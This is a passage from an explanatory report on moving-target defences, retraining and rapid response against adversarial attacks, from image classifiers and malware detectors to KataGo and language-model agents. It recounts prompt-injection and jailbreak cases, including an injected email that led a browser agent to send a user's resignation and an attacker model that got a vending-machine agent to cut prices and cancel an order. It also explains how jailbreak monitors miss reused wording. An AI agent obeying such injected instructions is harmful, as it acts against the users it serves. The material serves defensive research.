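Every input goes to all ten students, and Morphence returns the answer of the most confident one. The idea is that the adversarially trained students will be more confident about attacks and the others about ordinary images. The choice is deterministic, so the same image will get the same answer until the pool changes.

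The pool changes after a fixed number of queries, called the query budget. Let Q be the budget, T_q the time needed to answer a query, T_n the time needed to make a new pool, and K the number of pools in reserve. To avoid running out of pools, Amich and Eshete require that

K × Q × T_q > T_n

Suppose a new pool takes ten hours to make and the system answers ten queries a second. With five pools in reserve, it can change pools roughly every 72,000 queries, or every two hours. But that uses five pools in the time it takes to make one, so the query budget for each pool has to rise as the reserve shrinks. If traffic is steady, the system can't keep changing pools more than once every ten hours unless the provider makes several at once.

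Periodic replacement is still used in defense designs. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) applies it to models meant to detect falsified power-grid readings.

### How Morphence performed

*Morphence-2.0* compares the original system and its successor with fixed models. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that each classified correctly, with nine of the ten students adversarially trained:

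| Attack | Fixed model | Fixed, adversarially trained | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| One gradient step | 20% | 37% | 39% | 47% |
| Many gradient steps | 10% | 14% | 10% | 52% |
| Smallest change that works | 1% | 1% | 41% | 45% |
| Repeated queries | 39% | 59% | 63% | 75% |

Morphence avoided most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes on ordinary images. Its largest gain was against the attack that looks for the smallest change needed to fool the model. On handwritten digits, it classified 98% of these attacked images correctly, while the fixed models got every one wrong.

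But these tests favored Morphence over the undefended fixed model. In the three gradient-based attacks on Morphence, the attacker had white-box access only to the base model, which never answers queries. The results therefore show how well attacks on the base model transfer to the students. An image that barely fools the base model often fails to fool a student with a slightly different decision boundary. With the fixed model, the attacker could work directly on the model that would answer.

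Against attacks that took many gradient steps, Morphence did no better than the undefended model, even though the attacker never saw the pool. Its accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. This happened because the selection rule chose the most confident student, which for nearly all of these images was one without adversarial training. In a pool with nine adversarially trained students, a single student was therefore giving almost every answer.

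*Morphence-2.0* adds a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training images. Unusual inputs go to the adversarially trained students and the rest go to the other students. The table shows the stricter of two settings, which counts an input as unusual if it lies farther out than 90% of a sample of ordinary images. This setting sent all the images from the many-step attack to the adversarially trained students. The looser setting, with a cut-off of 95%, sent only 44% of them there. Accuracy under that attack was 28% with the looser setting, but accuracy on ordinary images was 83% instead of 79%.

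Most of this improvement came from recognising attacks, not from changing models. The attackers also did not try to fool the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for changes to the image that fool the students but keep it close to the training data.

The most direct test of switching was to build attacks by querying the first pool and then try the successful ones on four later pools. About 87% of them stopped working on handwritten digits, but only 21% did on CIFAR-10. The earlier calculation of what a provider gains by replacing a model every 1,000 inputs assumed that none would still work after the replacement.

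### Transfer sets the limit

Suppose a provider chooses one of n equally vulnerable models at random for each input. An attacker has an input that beats one of them, and it has a probability τ of beating each of the others. As with the random prompt markers, the attack succeeds with probability

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × τ

However many models the provider adds, this never falls below τ:

| Transfer rate τ | Two models | Ten models | 100 models |
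|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 54% | 16% | 8% |
| 17% | 59% | 25% | 18% |
| 86% | 93% | 87% | 86% |

Song and colleagues measured the first two transfer rates. The third is the rate for one-step attacks among Morphence students that had been retrained on different versions of CIFAR-10 but had no adversarial training. At that rate, attacking the pool is close to attacking a single model, and going from ten models to 100 lowers the attacker's chance of success by about one percentage point.

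The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much switching between language models might help. In the agent-hijacking contest described earlier, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. If those rates applied across a pool of ten models, such an attack would succeed 50% to 83% of the time. However, the contest did not test switching, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, so attacks that beat it probably transfer better than most.

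*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues that how well an attack transfers between models depends on the attack's strength and on how widely the models are spread among all those that fit the training data. In its experiments, the attacker knew one neural network completely while the others stayed secret, and combining the predictions of several networks was the most robust option.

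### Making the models less alike

Defenders can try to lower τ by training their models differently. Amich and Eshete measured what their altered training images achieved, before any adversarial training:

| Attack and images | Same training images | Different versions |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, digits | 88% | 80% |
| One gradient step, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 86% |
| Repeated queries, digits | 52% | 40% |
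| Repeated queries, CIFAR-10 | 84% | 78% |

Each figure is the share of successful attacks on one student that also worked on another. The different versions reduced transfer, but on CIFAR-10 more than three-quarters of the attacks still transferred. Adding more noise to the parameters generally reduced transfer further, but too much noise ruined the students. Adversarial training reduced transfer when only some of the students received it. When all four students in a test pool received it, transfer rose again because the students had become more alike.

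Another approach is to mix different types of model. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) does this for malware detection, using neural networks, decision trees, random forests (groups of decision trees) and support vector machines (which separate two classes with the widest possible gap). Some of the models also have adversarial training or other defences. StratDef scores each model at different levels of attack by adding several measures of accuracy and subtracting the rates of false alarms and missed malware. It then keeps either the five best models at each level or the best model of each type.

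StratDef randomly picks one of the chosen models to answer each input. One version sets the probabilities by solving the kind of game described earlier. Another ranks the models from worst (1) to best and makes each model's probability proportional to its rank, so three models would have probabilities of 17%, 33% and 50%. Both versions did better than choosing among the models with equal probability.

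Choosing the best model of each type generally worked better than choosing the five best overall. In the hardest test, where every input was an attack, StratDef classified up to 52.6% of Android samples correctly, compared with 7% for an undefended neural network. On Windows samples, it reached 100%. But some single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50% on Android and 90% on Windows, so much of StratDef's robustness seems to come from its individual models, and switching may add little.

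The version based on game theory used at most 30% of the chosen models against the strongest attacker. An attacker can more easily work out what the system contains when it uses few models, but using more raises the chance that a weak one will answer. More variety eases this tradeoff only if the added models are also robust.

### Four moving defences against malware

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested StratDef, Morphence, DeepMTD and MTDeep. DeepMTD works like Song and colleagues' system, and MTDeep uses game theory to choose among neural networks.

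None of the attackers knew they were facing a moving target defence. The black-box attackers saw only the detector's verdicts and knew roughly which program features it examined. The others, whom Rashid and Such call gray-box attackers, had the defender's training data but not its models or settings.

In the transfer attack, a black-box attacker sent about 1,400 to 1,500 programs to the detector and used its verdicts to train four substitute models: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The attacker then altered malicious programs to fool the substitutes, and tried a program on the detector only if it fooled at least three of the four. An alteration that works on such different models has a good chance of working on whichever model the defender uses.

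In the query attack, the attacker added features from harmless programs to a malicious one, and sometimes removed features, until the verdict changed. This resembles padding spam with good words. Black-box attackers chose the features at random, while gray-box attackers began with those most common in harmless programs. The table shows average evasion rates, with the highest rate against any defence in brackets:

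| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer | 56% (96%) | 50% (96%) | 13% (42%) |
| Black-box queries | 72% (99%) | 90% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Gray-box queries | 85% (99%) | 80% (100%) | 91% (94%) |

The average transfer rates include older attacks that used only neural networks as substitutes and usually did worse. They also count only programs that had already fooled the substitutes, so they overstate the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise. Attacks on the Windows samples were harder because the attacker could add features but not remove them. In all three datasets, the researchers altered lists of features without building or running the modified programs, although they ruled out changes likely to stop the malware from working.

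Most of the moving defences did no better against the transfer attack than a single adversarially trained neural network. StratDef and Morphence did better in some tests. The transfer attack beat StratDef less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo and had little success against Morphence on Windows. Black-box queries beat StratDef about 20% of the time on DREBIN. But gray-box queries could beat both defences. The comparison may favour StratDef, which Rashid and Such designed themselves for malware detection, whereas Morphence was designed and tested for images.

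Three of the four defences hardly changed during the tests. An altered program that beat DeepMTD, Morphence or MTDeep once beat the same system in all 100 further attempts. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, and MTDeep's calculations had led it to always use one model. Morphence gave the same answers until its query budget ran out. Only StratDef's answers varied, and a successful program beat it again in 95% of attempts on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR.

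The rule of blocking a program if any model flags it stopped every transfer attack on the Windows samples, but it caused many false alarms. In the earlier StratDef experiments, the same rule wrongly flagged up to 25% of harmless Android programs.

### Finding the query budget from outside

Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can work out when Morphence changes its models. They sent the same program 10,000 times and watched for changes in the verdict. It differed between queries 3,000 and 5,000, and again between 7,000 and 8,000. Every change fell on a multiple of 1,000, so they correctly inferred that the budget was 1,000 or less.

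An attacker who knows the query budget can finish an attack before the pool changes. With gray-box access, fewer than 80 queries beat most of the defences on DREBIN, so a budget of 1,000 queries would rarely interrupt the attack. Rashid and Such recommended that defenders also change models at random or after a certain time, not only in response to users' queries. They also recommended adding a stateful defence, which would have a good chance of detecting someone who sends the same program 10,000 times.

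### A secret that attackers cannot copy

Google has tried to limit transfer by making the model it uses differ in a secret way from any model an attacker can obtain. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the file type of attachments and send them to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public copy to find changes that made Magika misidentify malicious files. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and the team got altered malware past Gmail's whole detection system.

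The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, then developed a defence that relies on a small set of secrets, much as a cipher relies on its key. Against the new model, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. The defence, which Gmail now uses, reduced transfer much more than Morphence's altered training images did, without requiring Gmail to keep switching models. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy does not rule out query attacks or transfer attacks.

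## How much protection does regular retraining give?

Retraining on recent examples works better against ordinary drift than against deliberate attack, because an attacker can change tactics after each update. Even against drift, its benefits are limited.

### Retraining against drift

Malware detectors decay quickly. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that many published tests had hidden this because researchers had mixed old and new Android apps before dividing them into training and test sets. A detector could therefore learn from apps newer than the ones it was tested on. Some researchers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 out of 1, where F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Detectors did much worse on about 129,000 apps kept in date order.

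In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a detector on one year of apps. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They slowed the decline by having analysts label the new apps whose classifications were least certain, then retraining the detector with those labels. Their method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of this kind.

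A simple model shows what limits such updates. Suppose a detector misses a share e₀ of malware when its training data are fresh, and a further d for each month that the data age. If labels take L months to arrive and the provider retrains every k months, the average share missed is

e₀ + d × (L + k/2)

With e₀ = 2%, d = 3 percentage points and a two-month wait for labels, retraining every six months gives an average of 17%. Monthly retraining cuts this to 9.5%, but weekly retraining cuts it only to about 8.4%, because labels still take two months to arrive. At that point, labelling faster would help more than retraining more often.

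These studies use historical malware, whose authors were trying to avoid detection but weren't responding to the detector in the experiment. To measure how well retraining works against an attacker who does respond, researchers have to update a system and then let the attacker try again.

### How attackers beat KataGo

The most complete experiment of this kind uses the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

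In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing when ending the game would give the attacker more points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

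A new attacker they trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% at ten million visits, which can take a powerful home computer more than an hour per move.

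The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. But a Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server without computer help.

### Two years of fixes

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. A developer who tested the fix against only that attacker would have concluded that it worked.

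Wang, Gleave and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training, this time against the new version. It learned a slightly different way to build the ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the exercise on later versions. The table shows how a newly trained cyclic attacker did against each one at 4,096 visits:

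| KataGo version | Practice against the attack | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

The win rates after May 2023 show no sign that more training was making KataGo less vulnerable. They don't prove that it was getting weaker, since the attackers trained in different ways and for different lengths of time. At 65,536 visits, the new attacker won 27% of games against the December 2023 version and 56% against the May 2024 version.

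The attacker also needed far less computation to catch up than KataGo used in training. The May 2024 attacker started from the 2023 one and needed about 290 more GPU-days of training, a GPU-day being one day's work by one specialised processor. KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000. Nearly all of that went into ordinary play, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computation a dedicated defence would need. It does suggest that routine updates won't use up the resources of an attacker who can build on earlier work.

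Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use a ring, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the practice games. The 75% in the table was measured after that update.

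### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted to keep it strong in normal games, so they devoted only a small part of its training to the attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained it more heavily against attacks, over nine rounds. In each round, they had KataGo play the latest attacker in 18% of its practice games until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the hardened KataGo.

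When it used at least a little search, each hardened version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final version when that version searched with 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536.

The final version might have been unusually weak against that one attacker, which had developed alongside it. The team therefore trained another attacker, starting from an early version that did not yet use rings. It still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attack had remained effective at higher levels of search, so the nine rounds of retraining did make KataGo harder to beat.

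The training that gave KataGo this protection also weakened its ordinary play, and the hardened version lost 66% of ordinary games to the version it had started from. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them.

The team also tried a different type of neural network. KataGo's network relies mainly on local patterns, which could explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across the board. They built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against this program at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

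A later design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), alternated the two kinds of network layer and gave more encouraging results. On 24 recorded games from the original cyclic attack, the measured chance that the attack would work fell from 70% for a conventional network to 24% for the mixed one. Nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, so this result is comparable to KataGo's 50 wins in May 2023. The later rows of the table show that those wins guaranteed little.

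A Go program should be easy to defend, because an attacker can only make legal moves and a human amateur can counter all these ring attacks in much the same way. But KataGo apparently learned to handle the particular rings it had practised on without learning the general idea. The attackers had a great advantage in being able to play as many games as they liked against a private copy. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can limit that practice.

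### OpenAI's retraining loop

KataGo's developers responded to attacks that other people had published, while OpenAI has tried to find attacks on its products before others do. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, and any page or email the agent reads could contain a prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks.

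A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before finalizing it. When the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent further, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed, and releases the updated agent. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can use the same process on it.

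In one example, the attacking model planted an email with instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

This attacker sees reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public, which improves the company's chances of finding a weakness before outsiders do. OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a retrained agent when it published the description. But it gave no success rates from before or after the update, and said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

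Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported some numbers. GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward for each successful attack, while the defenders earned theirs for resisting attacks and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and uses its attacks to train the models it releases.

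To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the test environment from a prompt-injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

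An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. They succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI classes as direct prompt injection. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

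### The same attacker or a new one?

OpenAI measured the 0.05% in scenarios it had kept out of training, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose methods GPT-5.6 had learned to resist. GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. The equivalent figure in the KataGo experiments was the original attacker's 0 wins in 50 games, but about 1,155 GPU-days of further training raised its win rate to 47%.

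A more informative test would be to resume training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol and measure how much computing it needed to succeed again. OpenAI did not report such a test, though it said that continued training had uncovered new threats to existing models. The 0.05% success rate is also an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 2,000 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

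Some studies have tested jointly trained defenders against outside attackers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model together, then tried three established jailbreaking methods that adjust to their target. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite prompts, and GCG uses gradients to choose added text. The table shows attack success rates on a model from the Qwen family:

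| Attack | Original model | Earlier joint training method | New joint training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| TAP | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| GCG | 62% | 23% | 25% |
| The new method's own attacker | 56% | 41% | 11% |

The model resisted PAIR and TAP about as well as it resisted the attacker it had trained with, so its resistance carried over to them. Its resistance improved less against GCG, whose odd strings of text look nothing like the readable prompts used in training.

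How impressive this is depends on how good the outside attacks are. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger jailbreaking system. It keeps a collection of 200 ways to disguise a harmful request, combines up to three at a time, and learns which to try next when one fails. With the same limit of 60 queries per request, TAP succeeded on 1.5% of harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DARWIN on 78%. A developer who tested the model only with TAP would have thought it almost immune to jailbreaking.

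Qi and colleagues also used DARWIN to attack four released models that two earlier projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment, had trained jointly with attackers. It succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries. The result shows that a model trained this way can still be an easy target once it is static. These models had stopped changing when their developers released them, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the joint training had continued.

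The same project trained a guard classifier against DARWIN for 20 rounds, saving copies of both along the way and testing them against each other. Later versions of each side did better against earlier versions of the other. For example, the attacker with 150 disguises got past the guard from the 50-disguise stage 84% of the time.

The researchers then tested the guards on types of attack left out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the 50-disguise guard and 26% against the final one. When the attacker kept the same 50 disguises throughout training, the final rate was 49%, so the guard improved more when the attacker changed its disguises. The test prompts were new to the guards, but nobody revised them after seeing how the guards responded.

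A single round of training on a good set of attacks can provide much of the benefit of regular retraining. Qi and colleagues started with a guard that caught an average of 84.7% of harmful prompts across nine collections. Training it on a fixed set of attacks from the final version of DARWIN raised this to 89.6%, and the full series of rounds, in which the attacker and guard kept responding to each other, raised it to 95.0%. The fixed set therefore gave roughly half of the improvement, although building the final attacker took many rounds.

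### Training on harder attacks

Retraining also fails when the examples are too easy. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 standard prompt injections so that they blended into the agent's normal work. The attacker's goal stayed the same, but the agent performed several reasonable steps before doing anything harmful. The success rate rose from 8% to 54% against one defence, TSGuard, and from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections.

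Their own system, CoDeL, searches for such delayed attacks and retrains the agent on them in each round. The search is organised as a tree, with branches for when to insert the injection, which method to use and how to word it. It repeatedly picks the branch with the highest value of

(s/n) × D + C × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the branch, s is the number of successes, D is the average delay before the agent goes wrong (scaled from 0 to 1), N is the number of tries at the branch's parent, and C sets how much to explore. The first term favours attacks that work and stay hidden for a long time. The second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Once the agent learns to resist one kind of attack, that branch's success rate falls and the search moves elsewhere.

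In training, the agent gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 for a step that advances the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted one, so it can't do well by abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious. Yang and colleagues report that CoDeL cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2% on three standard collections of injections. They argue that most standard injections are too obvious for a low success rate to prove much, so they built a further set of 132 scenarios with delayed attacks.

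*AutoDojo* (2026) is a system that rewrites injections until they get past a given defence. It was designed so that if a developer trains a detector on its attacks, it can run again on the new detector. Its developers argue that any defence that judges text by its content is at a disadvantage, because the attacker can always respond to the latest version. The most robust defences in their tests, CaMeL and ROPE, instead restrict where an agent may get the information it uses in each action.

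Adding a defence can also give attackers a new target. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended the software of a simulated humanoid robot over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers began to target the new defence. This was a single run, so it may not be typical.

### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose a spammer can pad messages with words from news reports, fake quoted replies or office jargon. The provider retrains its filter every month, but only on the previous month's spam. In January the spammer uses news words. The February filter blocks those, so the spammer switches to fake replies, and in March to office jargon. The April filter is trained only on March's office-jargon spam, so the spammer can go back to news words.

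The filter fails here because it forgets. Training on new examples changes the same parameters that dealt with the old ones, and nothing in the new data preserves the filter's ability to catch the old spam. This leads to cycling, in which both sides keep changing but only repeat themselves. If the filter can catch only the last k tactics, a spammer with k + 1 tactics can rotate through them forever without inventing a new one. Each month's filter will still look excellent when tested on the previous month's spam.

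Systems that learn by playing against themselves can have the same problem, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one option and loses to another. In Go, the cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Researchers had expected this problem to matter less among very strong Go players.

Retraining on an archive of old attacks breaks the cycle. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), Shi, Yang and colleagues collect every successful jailbreak from each round, pair it with a suitable refusal, and retrain the model on the whole collection mixed with harmless requests. With this method, the spammer in the example would permanently lose each tactic after one use, if the filter learned to recognise it reliably.

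In the nine-round KataGo experiment, the defender kept beating the old attackers. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which still included games from every earlier round. It lost to the ninth attacker because that attacker's version of the ring was not in the data. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole family, but building one would require a much more efficient way to produce new attacks.

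The collection also has to be varied. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI noted that automated attackers often repeat strategies that already work, so a large archive may contain many copies of a few ideas. Further training may also erase methods that still work if an attacking model stores its skills only in its parameters, as Qi and colleagues point out. DARWIN avoids this by keeping its disguises in a written list, and it rejects new ones that closely resemble those already there.

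A model trained on an archive of only attacks would learn to block anything that looks like an attack, so 90% of the training examples for DARWIN's guard were harmless, and half of those used the same disguises as the harmful requests. The final guard allowed 80% of a set of harmless requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones. A guard trained without the disguised harmless examples allowed 59%, and one trained without any harmless examples allowed 25%.

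## How quickly can a defence learn from the attacks made on it?

OpenAI's retraining loop looks for attacks before outsiders find them, but some will still get through. When one does, the defender has to detect it, generalise from a few examples to other attacks of the same kind, and deploy a fix. If a spammer gets past a filter by padding messages with office jargon, someone has to notice the delivered spam, realise that other office jargon would work too, and install a better filter.

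Until then the spammer can keep using the trick. If they use it *a* times an hour, the total number of uses is

a × (T_detect + T_generalise + T_deploy)

where each T is the number of hours a step takes. Suppose the spammer sends 100 messages an hour, and the provider needs 72 hours to detect the trick, two to generalise from it and six to deploy the new filter. The spammer gets 8,000 messages through. Generalising instantly would stop only 200 of them, while halving the detection time would stop 3,600. If nobody ever notices the spam, the other two steps never begin.

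In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) distinguished proactive security, which makes a system harder to attack, from reactive security, which shortens the time needed to detect and repair the damage. They argued that increasing proactive security can reduce reactive security. If a classifier accepts only a narrow range of inputs, an attacker who gets past it must have learned what legitimate inputs look like. The attacks then resemble ordinary traffic so closely that the defender can hardly detect them or retrain against them. They proposed hiding the importance of some features from attackers, which makes the classifier easier to fool but successful attacks easier to detect.

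### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence for language models can generalise from very few examples. They used six jailbreaking strategies and prepared an altered version of each, to imitate an attacker who modifies an old attack after a fix:

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | Adds misspellings, translated words and random characters |
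| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a simple cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

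The defender saw one or a few successful examples of each strategy, but none of the altered versions. A language model then summarised how each example worked and wrote 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, with different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation".

The researchers compared five ways of using the generated attacks. In the first, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts. In the second, the researchers trained the guard classifier further on the attacks and on harmless prompts. In the third, they trained a small separate classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other two involved no training. One showed the guard the five most similar known attacks whenever it judged a prompt, and the other added wording to each user's prompt to neutralise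 known attacks.

Training the guard worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on the altered versions, averaged over three language models. The text-matching rules also cut success on the original strategies more than 15-fold, but did much worse on the altered ones. Most of the guard's improvement depended on the generated attacks. Without them, 12% of attacks succeeded across the original and altered strategies combined, compared with about 1.3% when the guard trained on all of them.

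All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The increase was smallest for the trained guard, but its training had included harmless WildChat prompts, which the original guard had probably never seen. It may therefore refuse harmless requests from other sources more often.

The experiment tests how well a defence generalises from attacks that have already been detected, but it doesn't test detection itself. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, for example through slow human review. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, instead of letting an attacker search for whatever the updated guard missed. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it.

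According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), several production systems already use the method, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which aim to prevent dangerous misuse of its models. Anthropic's plan for those safeguards also lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty programme and threat intelligence. The last three can reveal attacks that the classifiers missed.

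### Attacks that nobody notices

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector can keep itself up to date, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, arranged in date order. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The team then retrained the detector every week on the labels it had assigned to prompts, which no person checked. This detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. It did as well as one retrained each week on correct labels, because new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the previous week's detector to recognise them.

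Self-training also depended on having enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with 1% false alarms, slightly fewer than a detector that never changed. Retraining only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about did not help either. Chen, Ding and Wagner had improved their malware detector by concentrating on uncertain cases, but analysts labelled those cases for them.

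Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks for the effects of a jailbreak. When the language model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the wording that may have caused it from the harmful request. It then combines that wording with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the wording as a jailbreak.

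They tried both systems on two automated attacks unlike anything in the 2023 data. GCG adds odd strings of text to a request, and AutoDAN also searches automatically for text that makes a model comply. The table shows how many of the attacks that produced harmful answers each system caught:

| Attack | Self-trained detector | Monitor that checks effects |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

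Retraining would probably not have fixed the first detector. The detector missed 86% to 90% of attacks and would have added them to the next week's training data as harmless prompts, so it would have learned to keep allowing them.

The monitor wrongly flags about 1% of harmless prompts, which limits how much a defender can automate. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and 100 successful jailbreaks a day. The monitor would raise about 96 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, assuming the 95.9% detection rate it achieved on the 2023 jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show possible new attacks to analysts rather than to retrain a classifier automatically.

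If a monitor had an independent chance *q* of noticing each successful use of an attack, the attacker would get an average of 1/q successful uses, including the one it notices, or ten if q = 10%. But the chances are rarely independent. A classifier that misses a piece of text once will usually miss it every time, so an attacker who reuses the same wording may never trigger an alarm. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

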